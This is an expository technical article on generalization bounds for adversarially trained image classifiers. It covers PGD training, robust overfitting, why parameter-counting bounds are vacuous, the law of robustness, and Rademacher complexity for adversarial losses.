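# Generalization bounds for adversarial training that do not depend on the number of parameters

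## Adversarial training and the generalization gap it leaves

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. An attacker can often make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a photograph by shifting its pixels by amounts too small to notice. In adversarial training, the network learns to correctly classify inputs that contain the most damaging of these small changes. It may resist nearly every attack on its training images, but it resists far fewer on new images, and this difference is called the robust generalization gap.

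A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on this gap that requires no test data. Classical bounds grow with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Large image classifiers have tens of millions of parameters, so these bounds are far above any error the classifier could make. Several groups have therefore looked for bounds that do not depend on the parameter count.

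### The training problem

Write θ for the network's parameters (a list of p numbers), x for an input with d coordinates, and y for its correct label. The ordinary loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the network does on that one example. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The adversarial loss takes the worst value of ℓ over all permitted perturbations δ of the input:

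$$h(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \rho} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y).$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single coordinate, so the constraint lets an attacker change every pixel by up to the radius ρ. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Some experiments instead limit the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

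Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed robust training as a minimization wrapped around this maximization. On a training set of n examples the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \rho} \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate local maxima in δ. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside the permitted box and repeats one step:

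$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\rho,\rho]}\big(\delta + \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\big).$$

Here κ is the attack's step size, and clipping moves any coordinate outside the box back to its edge. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full κ. A tiny change in θ that turns a pixel's gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative therefore changes that pixel's step by 2κ.

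Once the perturbation δ has been computed, training updates the parameters as it would on ordinary data, θ ← θ − α∇ℓ(θ; x+δ, y), where α is the training step size and the gradient is taken with respect to θ with δ held fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when δ is an exact maximizer and the loss is continuously differentiable. Neither condition holds for the usual networks under PGD, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily in their runs. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher losses, though it does not rule out an isolated perturbation with a far higher loss.

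### Risk, gap and bound

Two averages of the adversarial loss matter. The population risk runs over the whole distribution D that generates the data, and the empirical risk runs over the training set S:

$$R_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, h(\theta; x, y), \qquad R_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Let A(S) be the parameters that a training algorithm A produces from the training set S. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) defines the robust generalization gap as the expected value of R_D(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) over the draw of S and the algorithm's random choices.

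A generalization bound is an inequality of the form gap ≤ B, where B depends on quantities such as the number of training steps, the radius ρ and n. Some bounds limit the average gap, while others limit the gap for all but a small fraction of possible training sets. The training loss plus B is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data.

A bound on the generalization gap is useful only if it is small enough. Classification error lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 3 on the gap is true of every classifier. Such a bound is called vacuous because it exceeds the greatest value the loss can take. A bound of 0.9 is not vacuous by this definition, but it may still be useless, since adding a training error of 0.2 gives a total above 1. Cross-entropy has no greatest value, so the loss must be capped before a bound on it can be classed as vacuous or not.

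### Robust overfitting

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported an early measurement of the gap. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the network classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. The same procedure left only a small gap on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

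Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, then tracked test error throughout training. On CIFAR-10 they used a 28-layer residual network with ten times the standard width, and attacked it at radius 8/255 with ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. They trained for 200 epochs (full passes over the data), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error (the error under attack) reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They named this late rise robust overfitting. Over the same period, error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

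The pattern recurred on every dataset Rice and colleagues tried. Robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at radius 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though that run continued the training of a released model and its final error fluctuated by almost nine points. Smoother step-size schedules did not eliminate the pattern, and neither penalties on the weights nor two common forms of data augmentation did better than stopping early. With a smaller network and 1,000 training images set aside to decide when to stop, they got a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, improved on this substantially, to 40.2%.

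In their experiments, doubling the network's width from 10 to 20 times the standard, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, lowered the final robust test error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the best from 43.2% to 41.8%. So more parameters did not make the network less robust on new images. The generalization gap may still not have shrunk, because a wider network also fits the perturbed training images better, and the training error may have fallen by more than the test error did.

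Robust overfitting is a rise in test error as training continues, whereas the robust generalization gap is the difference between test and training error at a given point in training. Early stopping removes most of the rise but still leaves a gap. Both depend on the perturbation radius ρ. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 runs at radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that overfitting was mild at the smallest radius and more severe at larger ones. A bound that does not depend on ρ cannot reproduce this pattern, which is one reason theorists have moved towards bounds that include ρ.

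### How far the gap has narrowed

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap for 229 models under common protocols. Its CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet-18, a medium-sized residual network, use a 20-step PGD attack. In the table below, training accuracy is test accuracy plus the gap.

| Training method | Clean test accuracy (%) | Test accuracy under attack (%) | Gap (points) | Training accuracy under attack (%) |
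|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83 | 49.46 | 25.02 | 74.48 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 53.15 | 16.12 | 69.27 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98 | 54.08 | 8.44 | 62.52 |

TRADES and adversarial logit pairing both add a penalty when the network's predictions on a clean image and its perturbed copy differ. Logit pairing cuts the gap between training and test accuracy under attack by two thirds, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Accuracy under attack falls by 12 points on training images and rises by under 5 on test images, and clean accuracy drops by 10. Ordinary training is the extreme case. Its gap is exactly zero because the attack succeeds on every image in both sets, so a small gap is useful only when the training loss is also low.

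Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy under PGD can overstate true robustness. When Zhang and colleagues tested the PGD-trained model with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, its test accuracy fell from 49.46% to 46.34%.

Newer work claims smaller gaps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a gap of 1.72 points for its own method on a ResNet-50 and 9.79 points on ImageNet with a vision transformer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the training problem so that the best and last checkpoints perform about equally, which removes the late rise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with up to 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size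 of the real training set, and found that scale still helped. The gap can be reduced, but plain PGD training, which most of the theory analyses, still leaves it at about 25 points on a medium-sized network.

That figure also limits how loose a useful bound can be. The ResNet-18 in the table has a gap in error of about 0.25, and any bound above 1 is vacuous, so a useful bound can be at most about four times the actual gap. For a wide network like that of Schmidt and colleagues, with a gap near 0.5, it can be at most about twice the gap.

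### Three senses of "dimension-free"

Authors call a bound dimension-free when it omits the parameter count p, the input dimension d, or the network's width and depth. These are separate properties. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to images of any size, so doubling an image's height and width quadruples d but can leave p unchanged. Doubling the network's width roughly quadruples p and leaves d unchanged.

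Tian and Mao's bound does not contain p, but one of its terms is proportional to ρ√d, because a perturbation that moves each of d pixels by ρ has Euclidean length ρ√d. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, that length is 1.74, about 55 times the change to any one pixel. A bound that multiplies one factor per layer may contain neither p nor d and still grow exponentially with depth. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds that do not contain p, d or depth. However, they do contain constants that limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change, and the theorems do not rule out those constants growing with the size of the network. A parameter-free bound is therefore one in which p does not appear explicitly, though the bound may still depend on p indirectly.

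Even when a bound on the gap omits d, the number of examples needed for low robust error can depend on d. Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two classes, each a spherical Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and set the spread so that a single example suffices for 1% ordinary error. To reach 1% robust error at a constant radius, a learner needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever algorithm it uses and however many parameters its model has. This theorem doesn't contradict a bound on the gap that omits d, because the gap can be small when the error is large. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error near one half on both training and test data. But if the gap is small on data of this kind, a learner with too few examples for low robust test error must also have high robust training error.

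### A reference run

We need actual numbers to check whether a bound is vacuous, and the same numbers for both bounds when comparing two. We use the following simplified training run, which is close to common practice, for all such calculations.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training set | CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 |
| Input dimension | d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| Network | WRN-34-10, p ≈ 46 million |
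| Perturbation radius | ρ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, in the ℓ∞ norm |
| Training steps | T = 80,000 |
| Step size | α = 0.01, constant |

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) ran all its experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. The 28-layer version has 36.5 million parameters, according to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The 34-layer version adds one block of two 3 × 3 convolutions at each of the widths 160, 320 and 640. A block of width w has 18w² weights, so the three blocks add 9.68 million, for a total of about 46.2 million.

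The number of steps comes from the schedule of Rice and colleagues, in which 200 epochs in batches of 128 images make about 78,000 updates. The constant step size departs further from their schedule, which began at 0.1 and had step sizes that add up to roughly 4,100, compared with 800 here. Bounds that grow with the total step size therefore look about five times better on the reference run than they would on the real one.

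The stability theorems, which limit how much swapping one training example can change the loss, also assume that each update uses one example rather than a batch of 128. Under that assumption, 80,000 updates cover the training set only 1.6 times, compared with about 205 times for batches. The difference largely cancels in a bound on the average effect of a swap, because a batch is 128 times more likely to contain the swapped example but gives it 1/128 of the weight.

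## Why bounds that count parameters say nothing about large networks

The classical way to prove a generalization bound is uniform convergence. It bounds the generalization gap for every network of a given architecture, including the one that training produces. With p parameters and n training examples, the bound is of order √(p/n). For the reference run this is about 30, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

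### A grid over the parameters

Cap the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1, and fix a parameter vector θ before drawing any data. The training loss R_S(θ) is then an average of n independent values, each with expectation R_D(θ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expectation:

$$P\big(R_D(\theta) - R_S(\theta) \ge t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This does not apply to a trained network, because training uses S to select θ and tends to find vectors that do well on S. A bound for the trained network has to hold for all θ at once. There are infinitely many values of θ, so the proof replaces them with a finite grid.

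1. Suppose every θ lies in a ball of radius B, and the loss changes by at most L per unit change of θ. Then (3B/r)^p grid points are enough to put one within distance r of every θ. The exponent is p because each parameter adds a direction to cover.
2. By the union bound, the chance that at least one grid point has a gap above t is at most the sum of the separate chances, (3B/r)^p e^(−2nt²). Set this equal to a small failure probability q and solve for t.
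3. Moving from any θ to its nearest grid point changes R_D and R_S by at most Lr each. Choosing r = 1/(Ln) makes the total change at most 2/n.

With probability at least 1 − q, every θ in the ball therefore satisfies

$$R_D(\theta) - R_S(\theta) \le \sqrt{\frac{p\,\ln(3BLn) + \ln(1/q)}{2n}} + \frac{2}{n}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this bound is √(p/n). It also holds for the adversarial loss, because if the ordinary loss has Lipschitz constant L in θ at every permitted perturbation, so does the maximum over perturbations. The radius ρ affects the bound only through L, which appears inside a logarithm, so the bound hardly changes between radii where robust overfitting is mild and those where it is severe.

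On the reference run, p/n is 46 million over 50,000, or 920, and its square root is about 30. With BL = 1, the logarithm in the full formula is about 12, which raises the bound to about 74. A cruder bound avoids B and L by counting the possible networks. A computer usually stores each parameter in 32 bits, so there are at most 2^(32p) different networks, and a union bound over all of them gives a bound of 101. Reducing √(p/n) to 1 would take 46 million training images, and reducing it to 0.25, the size of the gap on ResNet-18, would take 736 million.

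### The VC dimension

Another version, for classifiers, needs neither B nor L. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of a set of two-class classifiers is the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of labels. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − q, every classifier in the set has a gap of at most

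$$\sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(en/V)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/q)}{2n}}.$$

The formula is useful only when V is well below n. If V exceeds n, the set can fit any labels on some collection of n inputs.

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with k layers, He and Tao report an upper bound on V of order pk log p + pk², which increases with depth. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, quote the bound on the gap for a fully connected ReLU network as order depth times width over √n. For 5 layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, this expression is about 21.

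### What a vacuous bound implies

The argument against parameter counting has these premises:

1. For any one network fixed in advance, the training loss is close to the expected loss on new data.
2. Training picks the network after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every network that training could pick.
3. Training could pick any network of the architecture.
4. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks grows in proportion to p.
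5. Modern networks have hundreds of times more parameters than training examples.

Together they give a bound far above 1. A bound of 30 is consistent with a generalization gap of 0.25 or zero, so a vacuous bound is not evidence of overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, √(p/n) roughly doubled, but robust test error fell.

The most questionable premise is that training could pick any network. A defender of uniform convergence can also look for a better measure of an architecture's capacity than the number of parameters.

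### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that replacing the parameter count with another measure of the whole architecture would not help. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Random labels have no relation to the images, so accuracy on new images must stay near 10%. The table shows their runs without data augmentation or weight penalties, with the gaps and √(p/n) calculated from their figures.

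| Network | Parameters | √(p/n) | Gap, true labels (points) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Gap, random labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 5.3 | 23.9 | 99.8 | 90.0 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 5.9 | 47.6 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 4.9 | 49.5 | 99.3 | 88.7 |

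All four networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

A bound that depends only on the architecture and n has the same value for true and random labels. For the small Inception network, that value must be at least 0.90, the gap on random labels, so the bound cannot explain the gap of 0.14 on true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the inference by starting from the assumption that training effectively chooses from a simple class of networks. The gap would then be small on random labels too, and training error would be nearly as high as the unavoidable test error. Instead, training error was close to zero. The table also shows that p predicts the gap poorly, since the network with the fewest parameters has the largest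 gap on true labels.

Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account, but it doesn't give a useful bound for large networks either. It is the best match that any classifier in the set achieves with random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over those labels. A network that can fit every random labelling has a value near 1, the maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line at n distinct points and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of them. Each unit is then active only for its own input and those further along the line, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time, starting from the lowest input. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, and the reference network has about 450 times as many. The construction also implies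 that the VC dimension of two-layer networks is at least (p − d)/2, so no sharper analysis can remove p from the VC bound for these networks.

These experiments used ordinary training, so they do not show that an adversarially trained network can fit random labels under attack. They also do not rule out bounds that depend on the weights that training finds. Zhang and colleagues extended their criticism to uniform stability, the largest expected change in loss on any example when one training example is replaced. This quantity depends on the algorithm and not on the labels, so by itself it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

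### Only the networks that training reaches

After these results, many theorists applied uniform convergence to smaller sets of networks, such as those with small weight norms. Nagarajan and Kolter studied the smallest two-sided bound that this strategy could give. They excluded a fraction of training sets that is unlikely to be drawn and kept only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the rest. The smallest bound is then the largest difference between population error and training error over every pairing of a kept classifier with a kept training set. They constructed a problem in which this bound is close to 1 even though every kept classifier has a test error near zero.

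Each input in their problem has a few coordinates that determine the label, +1 or −1, and a much larger number of coordinates filled with Gaussian noise. The noise coordinates far outnumber the training examples. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step. Multiply its score by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

- On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 and the noise contributes almost nothing, because fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training set. The classifier is right.
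- On a training input, the noise adds about 32, because the classifier's weights contain that input's own noise. The total is about 36.
- On a training input whose noise has the opposite sign, the noise subtracts about 32. The total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

If all the noise in the training set changes sign, the classifier trained on the original set gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. Excluding unlikely training sets doesn't help, because if the excluded sets have a total probability of at most a quarter, both the original and its reversal remain at least half the time. A uniform convergence bound then has to cover this classifier on the reversed set, where its error is 1 even though its population error is near 0.

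Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. This produced another equally likely training set, but the network misclassified every point in it. In separate experiments on MNIST with a batch size of one, existing bounds based on weight norms grew roughly as n^0.68, where n is the number of training points, while test error fell as n^−0.43.

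The construction shows that even a clever restriction isn't guaranteed to make uniform convergence work, but it doesn't prove that every restriction fails for image classifiers. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and population error in both directions. On the reversed set, the training error exceeds the population error, which is the opposite of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter replied that existing techniques are all two-sided in effect. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats another exception, that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adversarial training commonly uses weight decay, so this exception is relevant here.

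Researchers still disagree about whether uniform convergence explains generalization in practical networks. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider the question open and cite five works against and six in favour. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative, and in some convex problems stability gives a small bound even though uniform convergence fails.

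### Robust learning with a small VC dimension

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for ordinary classification to be learnable under every distribution, even if it fails to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution. It is no longer necessary for learnability under every distribution when inputs can be adversarially perturbed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that a set of classifiers can have a VC dimension of at most 1 while its adversarial loss has an arbitrarily large one.

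Suppose m inputs are so far apart that their permitted perturbations do not overlap. For each of the 2^m subsets of these inputs, define a classifier that answers +1 everywhere except at one permitted perturbation of each input in the subset, and choose these exceptional points so that no two classifiers share one. If one classifier answers −1 at two points, every other classifier answers +1 at both. The classifiers therefore cannot label any two points in all four ways, so their VC dimension is at most 1. But an attacker can find the exceptional points, so under attack each classifier fails on exactly the inputs in its subset, and all 2^m patterns of failure occur.

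Montasser and colleagues combined such sets into one that cannot be robustly learned by any proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of the set. For every sample size there is a data distribution on which some member has zero robust error, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns a member with robust error above 1/8. An improper learner may return a classifier from outside the set, and Montasser and colleagues gave one that succeeds whenever the VC dimension is finite. It fits robust classifiers to many small subsets of the data and takes their majority vote. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

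Adversarial training is a proper learner, since it returns a network of the architecture it started with. The VC dimension of that architecture therefore does not by itself limit the robust gap. The grid bound above still applies, but it depends on p. The theorem does not show whether real architectures contain anything like these scattered points of failure.

### Smooth fitting needs about nd parameters

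A robust network's output changes little when its input changes little. One measure of this is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, written Λ here to keep it apart from L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that networks with few parameters cannot both fit noisy labels closely and have a small Λ. Let σ² be the label noise, the part of the variation in y that x cannot predict. With high probability, any function from a class with p parameters whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − τ satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

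$$\Lambda \ge \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Keeping Λ constant therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas fitting the labels requires only about n. The proof uses the same grid and union bound as before. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant Λ stays within about Λ/√d of its mean on most inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Such a function must take one of the values +1 and −1 with probability at most about e^(−d/Λ²). To fit n random labels, it must take that rare value on about half the inputs, which happens with probability of order e^(−nd/Λ²). The grid contains about e^p functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most e^(p − nd/Λ²), which is tiny unless Λ² is at least about nd/p.

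About nd parameters are also enough for well-separated data. Bubeck and Sellke placed a smooth bump on each training input, with the label as its height. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

On the reference run, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, about 3.3 times the network's 46 million parameters. Taken at face value, the law requires Λ to be at least about 1.8τ/σ. Since τ cannot exceed σ², τ/σ is at most σ, so the law gives only a weak lower bound on Λ when the labels have little noise. Real images also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, and they hope that the law holds with the effective dimension in place of d. If so, the reference network is large enough as long as CIFAR-10 has fewer than 920 effective dimensions.

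A network with p = nd has √(p/n) = √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. More data does not lower this value, because the required number of parameters grows in proportion to n. Even with 10 effective dimensions, √(p/n) would be about 3. So a parameter-counting bound is always vacuous for a network large enough to fit noisy data smoothly, and it gets worse as the dimension rises.

Rearranged, the law gives a better parameter-counting bound for smooth functions, of order Λ√(p/(nd)). Without constants, this is 0.55Λ on the reference run, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite classes implies a factor of about 100, which raises the value to 55Λ for data scaled to unit size.

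Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they called highly speculative. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the data has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law predicts that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that 10 to 100 billion would be needed, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

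The law concerns squared error and Euclidean distance rather than classification and ℓ∞ attacks. It also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so it may not apply when training is stopped early. The law relates training error to Λ, and the paper leaves its relation to robust test error as an open problem.

### Later versions of the law

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves weaker lower bounds on Λ for any bounded data. Λ must be at least of order √(n/p) for networks with p parameters, and at least of order n^(1/d) for any function. On the reference run these bounds are 0.03 and 1.004, too small to constrain a real network.

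*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes the original assumptions one at a time to cover log-concave data (a broader family than the Gaussian), mixtures of different distributions, functions with several outputs, and samples that depend on one another. The extension to several outputs brings the law closer to the setting of a ten-class classifier. All four proofs still use a finite grid over the parameters, so they do not remove the dependence on the parameter count p.

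von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They measured robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They call this class stability, which is unrelated to the algorithmic stability of later sections. For a finite set of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of its size, any classifier that fits the training data clearly better than the best achievable population error has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)) when p is large enough. A large average distance again requires p of order nd. The theorem assumes isoperimetry and some unavoidable error, and its constant has no stated value, so it gives no number for the reference run. For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues proved a similar law with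 a different measure, based on the network's output scores. They left open whether their bounds escape the failure that Nagarajan and Kolter described.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the link to robust generalization. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant Λ and clean training error R̂ (in squared loss). An attack of Euclidean radius ρ changes the output by at most Λρ, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂ + Λρ)². The robust error on new data is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. Subtracting gives

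$$\text{robust gap} \ge \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + \Lambda\rho\big)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.1, a perfect fit and Λρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on Λ, which remain of order n^(1/d) over the whole class and depend on ρ only for functions with small loss. Their results cover all bounded functions with a given Λ and do not involve the number of parameters, so they do not show that robust generalization requires a large network. However, for a smooth function that has fitted noisy labels, any correct bound on the robust gap, with or without p, must be at least as large as the right-hand side of the inequality.

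## Bounds based on weight norms and PAC-Bayes

The grid argument counts every parameter equally, even one whose value is close to zero. Norm-based bounds instead depend on how large the weights are. A network with millions of tiny weights can compute a simpler function than one with a few thousand large weights, so limiting the size of the weights might serve the same purpose as limiting their number. These bounds still use uniform convergence, but only over networks whose weights stay within the limit.

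### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity, the average best match with random labels, extends from classifiers to any set F of functions of a labelled example. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. Then

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

Now let F be the set of adversarial losses of the networks under study, capped between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − q, every network in the set satisfies

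$$R_D(\theta) \le R_S(\theta) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}.$$

For 50,000 examples and q = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, so the bound on the gap is vacuous unless the complexity is below 0.49.

### Linear classifiers

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out this quantity for linear classifiers, which label an input by the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩. Here an attacker's best move has a simple formula. To push the score away from the correct label y, the attacker shifts every coordinate by the full radius ρ against the sign of its weight. Coordinate j then contributes a loss of ρ|w_j|, and the total is

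$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\rho} y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle - \rho\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the dual norm of the ℓ∞ norm, meaning the largest inner product that w can have with a vector whose coordinates are all at most 1 in size.

Suppose the weights satisfy ‖w‖_a ≤ W for some a ≥ 1, where ‖w‖_a is the a-th root of the sum of |w_j|^a, and define b by 1/a + 1/b = 1. Write F for the ordinary scores and F̃ for the scores after the attack. Yin and colleagues proved that, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

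$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_S(F),\; c\,\rho W\frac{d^{1/b}}{\sqrt n}\Big\} \le \mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F) \le \mathfrak{R}_S(F) + \rho W\frac{d^{1/b}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The upper bound takes three steps:

1. Let u be the sum of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and let v be ρ times the sum of the σᵢ. The supremum in the definition is then over ⟨w, u⟩ − v‖w‖₁.
2. The largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ gives the ordinary complexity, because multiplying a random sign by a label leaves a random sign.
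3. The norm ‖w‖₁ is at most W d^(1/b), which it reaches when all weights have the same size. The sum of n random signs has an average size of at most √n, so after division by n the second term adds at most ρW d^(1/b)/√n.

The dimension term in the lower bound comes from the draws in which the signs sum to a negative number, when −v‖w‖₁ is positive. Equal-sized weights with the same signs as u maximize it without making ⟨w, u⟩ negative. In the other draws, w = 0 gives zero. Averaging the two cases leaves a dimension term of the same order as the one in the upper bound.

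The table gives the attack term for the reference data, with ρ = 8/255, d = 3,072 and W = 1.

| Constraint on the weights | Factor d^(1/b) | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights (a = 1) | 1 | 0.00014 |
| Euclidean length (a = 2) | 55 | 0.0078 |
| Largest single weight (a = ∞) | 3,072 | 0.43 |

Only the first constraint, on the ℓ1 norm, removes the input dimension, but it gives a small bound only for classifiers that rely on a small share of the pixels. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over all pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 55, so W would have to be at least 55 to allow it.

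The dimension in these formulas is d, the number of coordinates an attacker can move, and not the parameter count p. A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, so for it the two numbers are equal. They separate in a second theorem, on deep ReLU networks. The spectral norm ‖M‖₂ of a matrix M is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r, Yin and colleagues showed that the complexity under attack is at least

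$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. Neither width nor depth appears. Sharper images raise this lower bound and extra hidden units do not. It limits what a uniform convergence proof can achieve for this set of networks, and a particular trained network may still have a smaller gap.

The explicit d in the theorem matters less for images than it appears to. An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a Euclidean length of up to √d, so the ordinary complexity of a linear classifier can reach W√(d/n), or 0.25W on the reference data. The attack adds at most 0.0078W, and this worst-case increase of 3% does not account for the difference between ordinary and robust gaps.

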